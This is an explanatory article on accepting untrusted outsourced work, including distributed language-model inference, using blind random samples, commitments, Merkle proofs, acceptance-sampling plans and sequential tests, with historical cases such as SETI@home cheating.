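# Checking untrusted outsourced work with blind random samples and an independent judge

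## The problem and the steps of the check

A blind random check is a way to decide whether to accept a large amount of outsourced work without redoing all of it. The person who outsourced the work gets back thousands of results from people or machines they have no particular reason to trust. They pick a small number of these results at random and give them to an independent judge, who scores them without knowing who produced them. The scores are evidence about the quality of the unchecked results.

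Outsourced work is hard to check because, for many tasks, verifying an answer takes as much effort as producing it. Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008) studied this problem in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, for projects that spread computation over strangers' computers. They describe selfish contractors, who cut corners to get the reward with less work, and malicious ones, who want to do damage. Neither kind needs much skill to cheat. For example, if nearly every electronic coin that a bank sends out for verification is valid, a contractor can answer "valid" every time without doing any work and almost always be right.

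The *requester* hands out the work and decides whether to accept it. The *worker* is the untrusted person, machine, company or AI system that returns the outputs. A *lot* is the set of outputs covered by one decision, and a *defect* is an output that breaks a rule the requester wrote down before the check. The *judge*, who may be a person, a program or a model, scores the sampled outputs against that rule. Too many defects in the sample raise an alarm. The *detection probability* is the chance of an alarm when defects make up a stated share of the lot. It means little without that share, because a check that almost always catches a lot with 20% defects may usually miss one with 1%. A *false alarm* is an alarm about a worker or a lot that meets the standard.

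### A running example

Suppose a requester wants one particular language model (a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write more of it) to answer 10,000 questions. The requester lacks the hardware, so 20 workers take 500 questions each, run the model on their own machines and send back the answers. If it takes ten minutes to read an answer closely and look up its claims, checking all 10,000 would take one person nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year, while checking a hundred would take about two days. The requester has time to judge a few dozen answers, or at most a few hundred.

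People are building arrangements much like this one. *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) reports that two startups, Far Labs and Evolving Edge, are setting up marketplaces that pay the owners of idle consumer PCs to run AI models, and that an older competitor, Salad, lists more than 60,000 graphics processors active on its network each day. Others are planning volunteer versions. AuspexAI, a network for AI safety research still in its foundation phase, intends to pay its volunteers nothing and publish no rankings, but its organisers still list "untrusted-worker by default" among their principles.

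Instead of sampling, a requester could redo all the work, but one who could do that would probably not have outsourced it. A requester could also give each question to several workers and compare their answers. Sarmenta compared this method with sampling for volunteer computing in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*. Voting among workers means doing every task at least twice, whereas redoing a random tenth of the results lengthens the computation by only about 11%. Comparing answers also works only if two honest workers return the same thing, and two runs of a language model often produce different wording.

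The third alternative is cryptographic proof. The worker attaches to each output a mathematical certificate that a given program, run on a given input, produced it. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this adds several orders of magnitude more computation than running the model, often hours for a single answer. Some of the researchers work for Gradient, a company with an interest in the less computationally demanding method they propose, so they are not neutral on this point. Even if the proofs took no extra computation, they would leave a gap in the running example, because they establish only which program ran, and the right model can still write a false answer.

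A requester who samples gives up certainty about individual outputs. After 100 answers have been judged, nobody has read the other 9,900, and the requester knows only roughly how many of them are likely to be bad.

### What can be wrong with an output

The best-known early example of this problem came from SETI@home, a project that began in 1999 and sent recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope to volunteers' home computers. A program on each computer, the client, searched its piece of the recording for signs of an extraterrestrial signal. The project paid no money, but it published a ranking of who had processed the most, and that was enough to attract cheats. Belenkiy and colleagues describe two cases. In one, somebody released a patched client that performed no computation and returned bogus results. In the other, a user wrote an "optimized" client whose outputs the official client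 could not reproduce, though they were otherwise indistinguishable from genuine ones.

Patch-free-Processing's *SETI@home Quotations* (2001) collects Usenet posts by the project's staff from December 1999. In one, Matt Lebofsky admitted that the team could not tell whether results came from modified clients. His colleague Eric Korpela noted that the most likely fraud and the most likely error were both a null result, meaning a report that the recording contained nothing of interest. As in the bank's coin problem, an invented null result is nearly always correct, because nearly every recording contains nothing of interest.

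Biersdorfer (2001), in *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats*, reported that fewer than 1% of the project's work units appeared to have been tampered with. Yet David Anderson, the project's coordinator, estimated that in some months half of its resources had gone into catching cheats. The project ended up processing every piece of data several times and comparing the results.

The "optimized" client was less clearly a fraud. *The SETI@Home Protocol* (Andersen, 2000), a set of notes from a talk by David Molnar, records that several modified clients were in circulation, that they were faster but less accurate, and that their developers had not released the source code. A volunteer who installed one could sincerely have believed that it did the same job in less time.

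It helps to separate four kinds of bad output. A worker may *invent* an output without doing the work, as the patched client did. An output may be *corrupted*, meaning that the worker did the work but somebody altered the result afterwards or a fault damaged it. It may be *substituted*, which here means that another model wrote it under the name of the one the requester ordered. The "optimized" client is a similar case. Or it may be an *honest mistake*, where the worker did exactly what the requester asked and the result is still wrong. In the running example, the judge can check an answer by reading it and by running the ordered model again on the same question, and these two methods reveal different things.

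| Kind of defect | In the running example | Reading the answer | Rerunning the ordered model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented | A worker pastes stock paragraphs under the questions | Shows it, unless the guess is plausible or right | Gives a different answer, barring a lucky guess |
| Corrupted | Somebody changes a figure, or a transfer cuts the text short | Shows it if the judge can look up or miss the affected part | Gives a different answer |
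| Substituted | A smaller, cheaper model writes the answers | Often shows nothing, since the answers may be good | Gives a different answer, but so may an honest rerun |
| Honest mistake | The ordered model states a wrong date | Shows it | Can repeat the same mistake |

The last column assumes that a rerun gives the same result. Belenkiy and colleagues point out that a requester can check an answer by recomputing it only if the computation is deterministic. If a program makes random choices, as language models usually do when they write, the requester has to give the worker a seed, the starting number that fixes those choices.

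The basic result of a check is a count, such as six defects in a sample of 100, which cannot distinguish the four kinds. Checking both whether an answer is right and whether a rerun reproduces it gives a little more information. If the answer is wrong and the rerun reproduces it, the mistake is probably the model's and not the worker's. If the answer is right but the rerun differs, the cause may be substitution or just a different machine. Wong's *An Authentication Protocol in Web-computing* cites a protein-folding project in which the same code gave noticeably different results under Linux and Windows, and on processors from different makers. If the answer is wrong and the rerun differs, the cause could be invention, corruption, substitution or an honest mistake in setting up the model.

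The check cannot reveal intent. Wong distinguishes volunteers who cheat for credit from saboteurs who want to wreck the project, but either of them, or a failing memory chip, could produce the same bogus file. A requester who needs to know which it was has to look beyond the sampled outputs. The SETI@home team searched for duplicate results, and Korpela mentioned a 600-second limit that the project used in deciding whether to count a unit that came back suspiciously fast.

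### The steps in order

The requester first writes down what counts as a defect. In the running example, an answer might count as a defect if it fails to address the question or if a standard reference work contradicts it. Such a rule covers wrong answers from any cause. If the requester also cares which model wrote the answers, the rule has to include that too, and the judge will need a way to find out.

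A rule that misses what the requester wants can fail on a large scale. Pearl is a blockchain whose promoters advertise that the computers securing it also do useful AI work. Those computers earn coins by multiplying large tables of numbers, and the network checks the multiplication but not where the numbers came from. In *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, a preprint still under review, Basu (2026) reports that all 20 test proofs made with random numbers passed, and that a mining pool later accepted 44 submissions of the same sort. This did not require breaking the protocol, whose designers had stated openly that participants choose their own numbers. The check worked as designed, but it did not test whether the computers were doing useful AI work.

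Doing the work and getting accurate results are separate properties, but they are easy to confuse. HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI* describes a "proof-of-compute" with which Far Labs intends to verify both for its machines. Anderson made the same distinction in 2001 about a proposal from two Stanford students, Philippe Golle and Ilya Mironov, to plant known items in the data. He told Biersdorfer that this could confirm that a volunteer's computer had done all its work, but would not guarantee that the answer was correct.

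Next, each worker hands over all 500 answers before anybody draws the sample. If the files are too large, the worker can instead send a hash, which is a short string computed from a file. In practice, changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. Either submission is a *commitment*, a record that the worker cannot revise unnoticed. The protocol in Andersen's notes follows this order. The volunteer's computer does the work, hashes a transcript of the computation, and returns the hash with the result. The server then decides at random whether to audit that computer. If it does, it can redo the work unit, hash its own transcript, and check whether the two hashes match.

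The order matters because a worker who learned the sample in advance could answer those questions properly and invent the rest. But a commitment doesn't show that the work is good, because nonsense also has a valid hash. Checksums, the short codes that computers use to detect accidental damage, have a similar weakness. Sarmenta notes that a saboteur can take the program apart and work out how to produce valid checksums for bad data.

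Once the outputs can no longer be changed, the requester uses a random number generator to pick 100 of the 10,000, so that every output has the same chance of being picked. The first 100 to arrive, or the 100 that look odd, would not be a random sample.

The lot depends on what the requester wants to decide. If the requester wants to make one decision about the whole delivery, the lot is all 10,000 answers, and a sample of 100 will include about five from each worker. Whether one worker invented all 500 of their answers or all 20 workers invented 25 each, 5% of the lot is defective, and the sample will contain about five defects. The requester could sort the defects by worker afterwards and would probably notice if they all came from one person, but five answers are weak evidence for clearing any worker. A requester who wants a separate verdict on each worker has 20 lots of 500 and needs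 a large enough sample from each.

Before the judge sees the sampled answers, someone not involved in the judging removes anything that could reveal their origin, such as names, file paths, dates and the name of the model. Each answer gets a new number, and the judge does not see the list that links numbers to workers. The judge then marks each answer as sound or as a defect under the written rule. Judges sometimes mark sound answers as defects or miss real defects, and both kinds of mistake affect the defect count.

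The requester compares that count with a threshold chosen in advance. A threshold of one defect is often too strict. Suppose the ordered model gets 1% of such questions wrong even when a worker runs it faithfully, and the requester accepts that error rate. With a sample of 100 answers and an alarm at the first defect, the check would then raise a false alarm for a faithful worker about 63% of the time. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but lets more bad lots through. The requester has to set the threshold before seeing the results, because a requester who has already seen three defects and needs the answers soon can easily decide that three is acceptable.

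Last, the requester acts on the result. Correcting only the defects in the sample and accepting the rest achieves almost nothing, because if six of the 100 sampled answers are defective, the lot probably contains about 600 defects. When a worker is caught submitting a bad result, Sarmenta's remedy is to throw out everything that worker has submitted, have it done again, and bar the worker from the project. That seems harsh where the defects could be honest mistakes, and it would be reasonable to check a larger sample of the worker's answers first. Barring also works only if the worker can't rejoin. Anderson found it fairly easy to cancel the accounts of cheats on SETI@home, but they could then open new ones.

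## How many outputs to check

Suppose for now that the judge makes no mistakes. The judge can still flag only defects that are in the sample, so the basic quantity is the chance that a random sample contains none of the defects in the lot.

### The chance of missing every defect

One of the 20 workers in the running example returned 500 answers and invented 25 of them. The requester checks three of the 500 at random. The first is sound with probability 475/500. If it is, the second is sound with probability 474/499, and if both are, the third is sound with probability 473/498. Multiplying the three fractions gives a probability of 0.857 that the checks find only sound answers, so the detection probability is about 14%.

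The same reasoning works for any lot of N outputs with D defects and a sample of n:

chance of a miss = (N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

This is the zero-defect case of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a finite collection without putting anything back. When the lot is much larger than the sample, the fractions barely change from one draw to the next, and each is close to 1 − p, where p is the defect rate D/N. The formula then shrinks to

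chance of a miss ≈ (1 − p)^n

If 5% of 10,000 answers are defective, the chance that 59 random checks find no defects is 4.85% by the short formula and 4.81% by the exact one. The short formula slightly overestimates this chance because it ignores that each sound answer drawn makes the next one a little more likely to be defective.

A requester usually wants to go the other way, from an acceptable chance of a miss to a sample size. Call the acceptable chance β. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to β and taking logarithms gives

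n = ln(β) / ln(1 − p)

For a 5% defect rate and a 5% chance of a miss, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, which the requester rounds up to 59.

| Defect rate in the lot | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Halving the defect rate you want to detect roughly doubles the number of checks you need, while raising the chance of detection from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

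Plant-health inspectors use the same formula to look for pests in shipments too large to examine completely. The European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization's standard *Sampling of consignments for visual phytosanitary inspection* (2006) leaves both numbers to the authorities. They commonly require a 99% chance of detection for plants intended for planting, and 80% to 95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. Both numbers depend on how much harm a missed pest would do, so they can't be derived mathematically.

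### Detection limits and the rule of three

Often the budget fixes the sample size, and the requester wants to know what it can find. Solving the same equation for p gives the detection limit:

p = 1 − β^(1/n)

A random sample has a 95% chance of including at least one bad answer when the error rate is about 14% for 20 checks, 5.8% for 50 and 3% for 100. In the running example, a lot of 10,000 answers with nearly 300 bad ones would still produce a clean sample of 100 about one time in 20.

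The rule of three gives the sample size as about 3/p and the detection limit as about 3/n, with no need for a calculator. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a single death or complication. If nothing has gone wrong in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit on the risk is 3/n. The rule is poor for very small samples. With three checks, it gives a limit of 100%, but the correct limit is 63%.

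### Why the size of the lot hardly matters

The short formula does not include the number of outputs in the lot. The chance of drawing a defect depends on the share of the remaining outputs that are defects, and removing a few dozen outputs from thousands hardly changes that share. A lot ten times as large therefore does not need a sample ten times as large, though many people expect it to.

In *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, Wendelberger calculated exact sample sizes for the nuclear inventories at Los Alamos National Laboratory. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one defective item when 3%, 5% or 10% of the items are defective, inspectors need to check 99, 59 or 29 items respectively, whether the inventory holds 15,000 items or 10 million.

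Checking a fixed percentage of every lot works badly because it checks too few items in small lots and more than most purposes require in large ones. EPPO gives figures for trucks on which 10% of the boxes contain an infested plant. If inspectors open 2% of the boxes, they open four on a truck with 200 boxes and find the problem 34% of the time. On a truck with 3,000 boxes, they open 60 and find it 99.8% of the time. They would find it about 95% of the time on either truck by opening 27 to 29 boxes.

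The best-known use of this fact in computing is checking stored files. A client leaves a large file with a storage company, which might quietly delete parts that nobody reads and resell the space. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues describe a way for the client to check the file without downloading it. Before uploading the file, the client computes a short tag for each block of data. Later the client picks random blocks, and the company's server must combine those blocks and their tags into a short proof, which it can't do if the blocks are gone. If the file has 10,000 blocks and the server has corrupted 1% of them, checking 460 random blocks detects the corruption with a probability above 99%. In the team's tests, sampling cut the time to verify a 64-megabyte file from 1.8 seconds to about 0.4.

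Their figure of 460 is close to the 459 in the table above, which was calculated without using the lot size. EPPO's exact figure for a lot of 10,000 is 448, so knowing the lot size saves about a dozen checks. A client with a file of a million blocks would still need to check only about 460.

### When the lot is small

Lot size matters once the sample is a large part of the lot. To detect a 3% defect rate among 100 items, Los Alamos inspectors need 63 checks, rather than the 99 they would need for a very large lot. EPPO's rule is to use the exact calculation when the sample exceeds 5% of the lot. A requester who wants a separate verdict on a worker with 500 answers would therefore need the exact calculation for any sample of more than 25.

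Nuclear inspectors have a convenient formula for the sample size. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, gives it as the first step of a method consistent with the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material. The inspectors start from a number of defects, D, rather than a defect rate. D is the number of containers somebody would have to tamper with to obtain a worrying amount of material.

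The formula follows from looking at the defects one at a time. A particular defect has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping. If the D defects escaped independently of one another, the chance that all of them escape would be (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

For the worker who invented 25 of the 500 answers, β^(1/D) is 0.05^(1/25), or 0.887. The formula gives 500 × (1 − 0.887) = 56.5, which rounds up to 57 checks. If the worker had invented only five answers, the formula would give 226 checks, nearly half the lot.

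The escapes are not quite independent. Once one defect falls outside the sample, slightly fewer unchecked outputs remain where the others could be, so the true chance of missing them all is a little lower than the formula's. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, Krieger and Burr found that the exact calculation requires the same number of samples or up to three fewer in the IAEA's work. In the example, it requires 56, one fewer than the formula.

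Wendelberger points out that software for the exact formula can return the wrong sample size when the number of defects isn't whole. Three percent of 78 items is 2.34 defects, which is impossible, but a program may accept that number and return a sample size of 56. Treating the inventory as a mixture of cases with two defects and cases with three gives the correct answer, 58. A requester can avoid the problem by choosing a whole number of defects from the start.

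### The cost of zero tolerance

All these sample sizes assume that a single defect is enough to fail the check. That is reasonable when checking for smuggled plutonium, because an honest inventory should have no defects. But an honest worker whose model gets 1% of the questions wrong would fail the 59-item check about 45% of the time.

Making the sample larger under the same rule only makes this worse. With 299 checks the requester would raise a false alarm about an honest worker 95% of the time. A higher threshold helps, provided that the requester also checks more outputs to compensate. The largest number of defects that a lot can show in the sample and still pass is the *acceptance number*, usually written c. To calculate the chance that a bad lot passes, the requester adds up the probabilities of finding 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c defects. Every plan in this table lets a lot with 5% defects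 through no more than 5% of the time:

| Defects allowed (c) | Checks needed | Chance that a worker with 1% mistakes fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 45% |
| 1 | 93 | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 13% |
| 3 | 153 | 7% |
| 4 | 181 | 4% |

A requester who wants both kinds of error below 5% therefore needs about three times as many checks as the zero-tolerance plan. The number of checks depends on how far apart the acceptable and unacceptable defect rates are. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an example with a lot of 500 items in which 5% defects are acceptable. If the buyer wants to reject lots with 15% defects four times out of five, 51 checks are enough. Rejecting lots with 8% defects equally often takes 226 checks.

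Acceptance sampling began at the Bell telephone company, where engineers had to decide whether to accept batches of manufactured parts. Dodge and Romig's *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) set out an economical procedure, and they later published tables for everyday use. They called the chance of accepting a bad batch the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a normal one the producer's risk. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American military applied the method to bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so the military could not test every one.

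*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) gives an example in which zero tolerance increases the total work. A factory receives lots of 1,000 parts, normally with 0.45% defects, and wants to accept a lot with 3% defects no more than 10% of the time. When a lot fails, inspectors check all the remaining parts. With zero tolerance, a sample of 75 is enough, but 28.7% of normal lots fail, so inspectors check 340 parts per lot on average. With a sample of 170 and two defects allowed, only 4.2% of normal lots fail, and the average falls to 205. It isn't practical for the requester in the running example to inspect a whole failed lot, but a failed lot will still cause other problems, such as a dispute with the worker or paying for the work again.

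A plan's *operating characteristic curve* plots the chance of accepting a lot against the share of defects in it. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes this curve as the main tool for examining a plan. With 153 checks and three defects allowed, a lot with 1% defects passes 93% of the time, a lot with 2% passes 63% of the time, a lot with 3% passes 32% of the time and a lot with 5% passes 5% of the time. A lot with twice the acceptable defect rate will therefore usually pass. More checks make the curve steeper, but only checking everything makes it a vertical step. With any sample, the verdict depends largely on luck when the defect rate falls between acceptable and unacceptable, and the requester should choose a plan knowing where that range lies.

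### Stopping early

A fixed plan wastes effort on easy cases. If eight of the first 20 answers are invented, there is little reason to read another 133. Dodge and Romig's double sampling was an early way to avoid this. The inspector takes a small first sample, accepts or rejects the work at once if the result is clearly good or bad, and takes a second sample only if it is in between.

*Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two plans for a lot of 1,000 items. The single plan checks 134 items and accepts the lot if it finds no more than three defects. The double plan first checks 88 items, accepting the lot if it finds no more than one defect and rejecting it if it finds four or more. If it finds two or three, it checks another 88 and accepts the lot if the total is no more than four. Both plans accept a lot with 5% defects about 8% of the time. The double plan accepts good lots slightly more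 often, and for a lot with 1% defects it needs only about 106 checks on average.

In sequential testing, the checker goes further and decides after every item whether to continue. The usual method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing*, from the US Department of Defense's Reliability Analysis Center (RAC), works through the test for devices that either survive or fail. The same steps apply to answers from a language model.

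Suppose that a defect rate of 1% is acceptable and 5% is not, and that the requester tolerates a 5% chance of rejecting a good lot and a 5% chance of accepting a bad one. After each judged answer, the requester updates a ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at a defect rate of 5% divided by their probability at 1%. The ratio starts at 1. A sound answer multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, because sound answers are slightly rarer in a bad lot. A defect multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5. The requester rejects the lot when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19. In general, if α is the tolerated chance of rejecting a good lot and β is the tolerated chance of accepting a bad one, the upper limit is (1 − β)/α and the lower limit is β/(1 − α).

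One defect therefore offsets 39 sound answers. The requester accepts the work after checking 72 answers if none are defective, or after 112 if one is. The requester rejects it if two of the first eight answers are defective, or three of the first 48.

The fixed plan with similar error rates always needs 181 checks. The sequential test needs about 113 on average if the lot has 1% defects and about 79 if it has 5%. Lots between those rates take the most checks, about 158 on average at 2.5% defects. An unlucky run can go well past 181, so the requester can't know in advance how much of the judge's time to book. *Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that staged testing is impractical when each result takes days to arrive, as with microbiological tests on food. The sequential test suits a judge who reads answers one after another. It also suits a single large delivery, since BSI's *Sequential sampling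 plans for inspection by attributes*, an international standard, allows sequential plans for an isolated lot if the lot is large and the expected defect rate is well below 10%.

The requester must set these limits in advance, like the threshold of a fixed plan. If the requester stops a fixed plan early because the results look good so far, the procedure has changed and the error rates calculated for that plan no longer apply.

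### One verdict or twenty

Across the whole delivery, 60 checks are enough to detect a 5% defect rate with 95% probability. What the requester finds also depends on how they divide those checks among the 20 workers.

| How the requester distributes 60 checks | One worker invents all 500 answers | All 20 workers invent 25 each | One worker invents 25, the rest none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three from each worker | 100% | 95% | 14% |
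| 60 at random from the whole delivery | 95% | 95% | 14% |
| 20 from each of three random workers | 15% | 96% | 10% |

Taking three answers from each worker is *stratified* sampling, in which the requester divides the lot into groups and samples each at random. Here it requires no extra checking and is certain to catch a worwho invents everything, since any three of that worker's answers will be bad. When the defects are spread evenly, it does as well as an ordinary random sample. Dodge and Romig recommended it for lots whose quality might vary from one part to another.

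Concentrating the checks on a few workers is much riskier. When only one worker is bad, it misses that worker 85% of the time, though it might be convenient because the judge has fewer files to open. EPPO describes the same problem with pests. They tend to cluster in particular boxes, so inspectors who examine every plant in a few boxes are less likely to find an infestation.

The last column of the table shows that 60 checks spread across all the workers will probably miss a single worker who invents 5% of their work. This may not matter to a requester who cares only about the delivery as a whole, since only 0.25% of it is defective, but it will matter to one who pays, bans or rehires workers individually. To have a 95% chance of catching such a worker, the requester needs 56 checks on that worker, or 1,120 checks for all 20 workers. At ten minutes each, that is about 187 hours of reading,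 compared with ten hours for the pooled check.

Even 1,120 checks are too few if honest workers make mistakes. If each worker gets 56 checks and a single error means failing, the model's 1% error rate would fail about nine out of 20 honest workers. Keeping the chances of failing an honest worker and passing a dishonest one both near 5% takes well over 100 checks per worker. Even with a 5% chance of a false alarm for each worker, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 honest workers would fail.

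To reduce the amount of checking, the requester can check three answers from each worker and look more closely only at workers whose sample contains a defect. This reliably finds workers who invent most of their answers. However, 86% of workers who invent 5% of their answers will still pass, so the requester can't use this method to certify anyone.

When work keeps arriving, the requester can spread the checking over time. *Dynamic and Goal-Based Quality Management for Human-Based Electronic Services* (Kern, Thies and colleagues, 2012) applies factory quality-control methods to small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker's output is sampled separately, because the workers act independently of one another. Using another of Dodge's plans, the requester first checks everything a new worker returns. After a set number of defect-free results in a row, the requester checks only a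 random fraction, then goes back to checking everything at the next defect. Reliable workers soon need little checking. The method assumes that a worker's error rate changes only slowly, which would not be true of someone who behaved well until the checks became rare.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the requester checks 100 of the 10,000 answers and finds no defects. If 3% or more of the answers were bad, a clean sample would turn up at most about 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that fewer than 3% of the answers are bad. That probability also depends on how likely a bad lot was before the check.

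Suppose experience suggests that one worker in five invents 5% of their answers and that the others invent none. After three clean checks on a worker, the probability that the worker is a cheat falls only from 20% to about 18%. After 56 clean checks, it is about 1%. If cheats were much rarer to begin with, both probabilities would be lower with the same check results.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, which deals with events that have not yet occurred in the data, argues for including such background knowledge openly. Using the upper 95% limit as an estimate can lead to bad decisions, even though it may look cautious. A requester who found no defects in 100 checks and then budgets for correcting 300 bad answers has planned for a number near the highest the evidence allows. For most workers with a good record, the likely number is far smaller.

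People also misuse the rule of three to make predictions. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) criticises the idea that three is a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in a future sample. If the true defect rate were at the 3% limit, a second sample of 100 would contain more than three defects about 35% of the time.

The most serious limitation is that random samples usually miss defects that are rare and grave. Suppose that one of the 10,000 answers recommends a lethal dose of a medicine. A sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it, and the requester would have to check 9,500 answers to have a 95% chance. Even if there were ten such answers, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding at least one would require 2,588 checks. The formulas don't account for how much harm each defect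 does, so a low detection limit is reassuring only when the harm grows with the number of defects.

Ateniese and colleagues face the same problem with stored files, where changing a single bit can make an encrypted file unreadable. They add redundant blocks so that the owner can rebuild a few missing ones. A server that destroys too many blocks for the file to be recovered will probably fail the random check. They report that, with reasonable settings, this reduces the chance of undetected loss from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion. Answers to separate questions have no such redundancy, because the bad answer can't be reconstructed from the 9,999 sound ones.

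The requester can treat the dangerous questions as a separate lot. Los Alamos applies a stricter standard to its most sensitive material, where it looks for a 3% defect rate, than to its least sensitive categories, where it looks for 10%. Dodge and Romig noted that sampling may be unsuitable for properties of vital importance when it is feasible to inspect every item. If 200 of the 10,000 questions concern medicine doses, reading all 200 answers would take about 33 hours and would find the lethal one. A random sample of 200 from the whole delivery would miss it 98% of the time.

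## Random selection and blinding: what must be hidden from whom

The sample sizes in the last section hold no matter where the defects are. A worker who invents 25 of 500 answers might choose the last 25, the hardest 25 or the 25 that look least interesting, and 56 random checks will still include at least one of them 95% of the time. The only randomness in that calculation is the requester's draw, so the requester doesn't have to assume anything about how the worker behaves, provided that the worker can't predict the draw.

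### Why the sample must be unpredictable

Suppose the requester reads the first 25 answers in each worker's file because they are the easiest to reach. A worker who knows this can answer those 25 questions properly and invent the other 475 answers. The requester will find no defects and calculate a detection limit of 11%, even though 95% of the file is invented. Checking every twentieth answer is no better once the worker notices the pattern. Convenience samples can mislead even if nobody cheats. If a worker's graphics card starts to fail halfway through the job, the first 25 answers will all be fine.

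The guarantee from a random check is harder to work out when the work arrives one answer at a time and the requester checks some answers along the way, because the worker may learn which earlier answers were checked and change their behaviour in response. *An efficient method for spot-checking quantum properties with sequential trials* (Zhang, Seshadri and Knill, 2026) solves this problem for physicists who want to know whether a device keeps producing good quantum states. Measuring a state can destroy it, and the physicists want to use most of the states, so they test only some. Meanwhile, the device may drift, or somebody may tamper with it. Earlier methods for such sequences assumed that the states were independent of one another or that the device had no memory.

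Zhang and colleagues replace those assumptions with a condition they call free choice. Before each trial, the experimenter decides at random whether to check it. The trial's quality may depend on everything that has happened so far but, given that history, not on whether the trial gets checked. A worker who knew the schedule would violate the condition.

Suppose the requester checks each answer with a probability of 1% as it arrives, and rejects the work at the first defect. Each invented answer then has a 99% chance of going unchecked, whatever the worker has seen before. The chance that k invented answers all get through is 0.99^k, which falls below 5% at k = 299. Over 10,000 answers, the requester makes 100 checks on average and has a detection limit of about 3%, the same as with a random sample of that size from a finished lot.

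The general method also covers checks that find some defects. The analyst keeps a running product, W, and multiplies it by a factor after each trial. The factor is a fixed number if nobody checked the trial, and otherwise depends on what the check found. Let S be the total quality of the unchecked trials and β a constant chosen in advance. The analyst picks the factors so that W × e^(−βS) has an expected value of at most 1, however the device behaves. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can exceed 20 no more than one time in 20. With 95% confidence, therefore,

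S ≥ (ln W − ln 20) / β

In the example with 1% checks, each defect counts as −1 and each sound answer as 0. The factor is 0 if a check finds a defect and 1 otherwise, and β is −ln(0.99). If no check finds a defect, W stays at 1, and the formula gives a limit of 298 unchecked defects.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the average number of checks needed for a given precision and confidence stays constant as the number of trials grows. If the requester receives a million answers and checks each with a probability of one in 10,000, they still make 100 checks on average, and the limit is still about 3%.

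### Fixing the outputs before the draw

In the running example, the requester can collect all 10,000 answers before the draw, since they total only a few tens of megabytes of text. In other jobs, the requester never receives most of the outputs. *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*, by Murugesan and Du, gives the example of a customer who pays $200 to have two molecules matched in 100 million configurations and wants only the best 100. The contractor returns 100 results, and the customer can't tell whether anyone computed the rest.

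In *Uncheatable grid computing*, Du, Jia and colleagues (2004) proposed combining random sampling with a Merkle tree, a structure in which one short hash commits the worker to a long list of results. Murugesan and Du illustrate it with eight results, of which the first four are 3, 8, 18 and 7. The worker hashes 3 and 8 together to get C, 18 and 7 to get D, and then C and D to get A. The other four results give B in the same way, and hashing A and B gives the root, R. The worker sends R to the requester, who only then chooses which results to check.

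Suppose the requester picks the second result. The worker sends 8, 3, D and B. The requester hashes 3 with 8, hashes the output with D, and then hashes that output with B. If the final hash equals R, the 8 was in the list when the worker committed, because finding other values that lead to the same root is practically impossible. The requester then recomputes the second result to check whether 8 is correct.

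The amount of data sent grows slowly, since doubling the list adds only one hash to each sampled result. For a docking program that calculated 10 billion scores, with a sample of 1,000, Murugesan and Du put the data sent at 0.53 megabytes, compared with 20 gigabytes for sending every score. The requester repeated one ten-millionth of the computation.

Working systems use the same construction. TIG's *Probabilistic Verification* describes a network whose participants run algorithms on benchmark problems and must supply a Merkle proof for each randomly sampled result. In its example, a participant pads a submission until half of the solutions are fake, and three samples would catch this 87.5% of the time. Three samples would usually miss a participant who faked only 5%.

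The random choice also has to come from somewhere the worker can't influence. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which concerns proofs that a language model ran as ordered, explains why calculating the sample from the root by a fixed rule fails, even though nobody can predict a hash. The worker can fake part of the record, compute the root, look at which parts the rule selects, and start again with a trivial change if the sample would expose the fakes. With 5% of the outputs invented and 59 checks, a clean sample comes up about once in 21 attempts. A computer can hash a few thousand short texts in less than a second, so the 95% detection probability gives almost no protection.

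A single requester avoids this by drawing the sample after receiving the root. A public network may have no one whom everyone trusts to make the draw, so Wang and colleagues use a verifiable random function, which produces an unpredictable number and a proof that it was computed correctly. The network computes this number only after every participant has posted a commitment.

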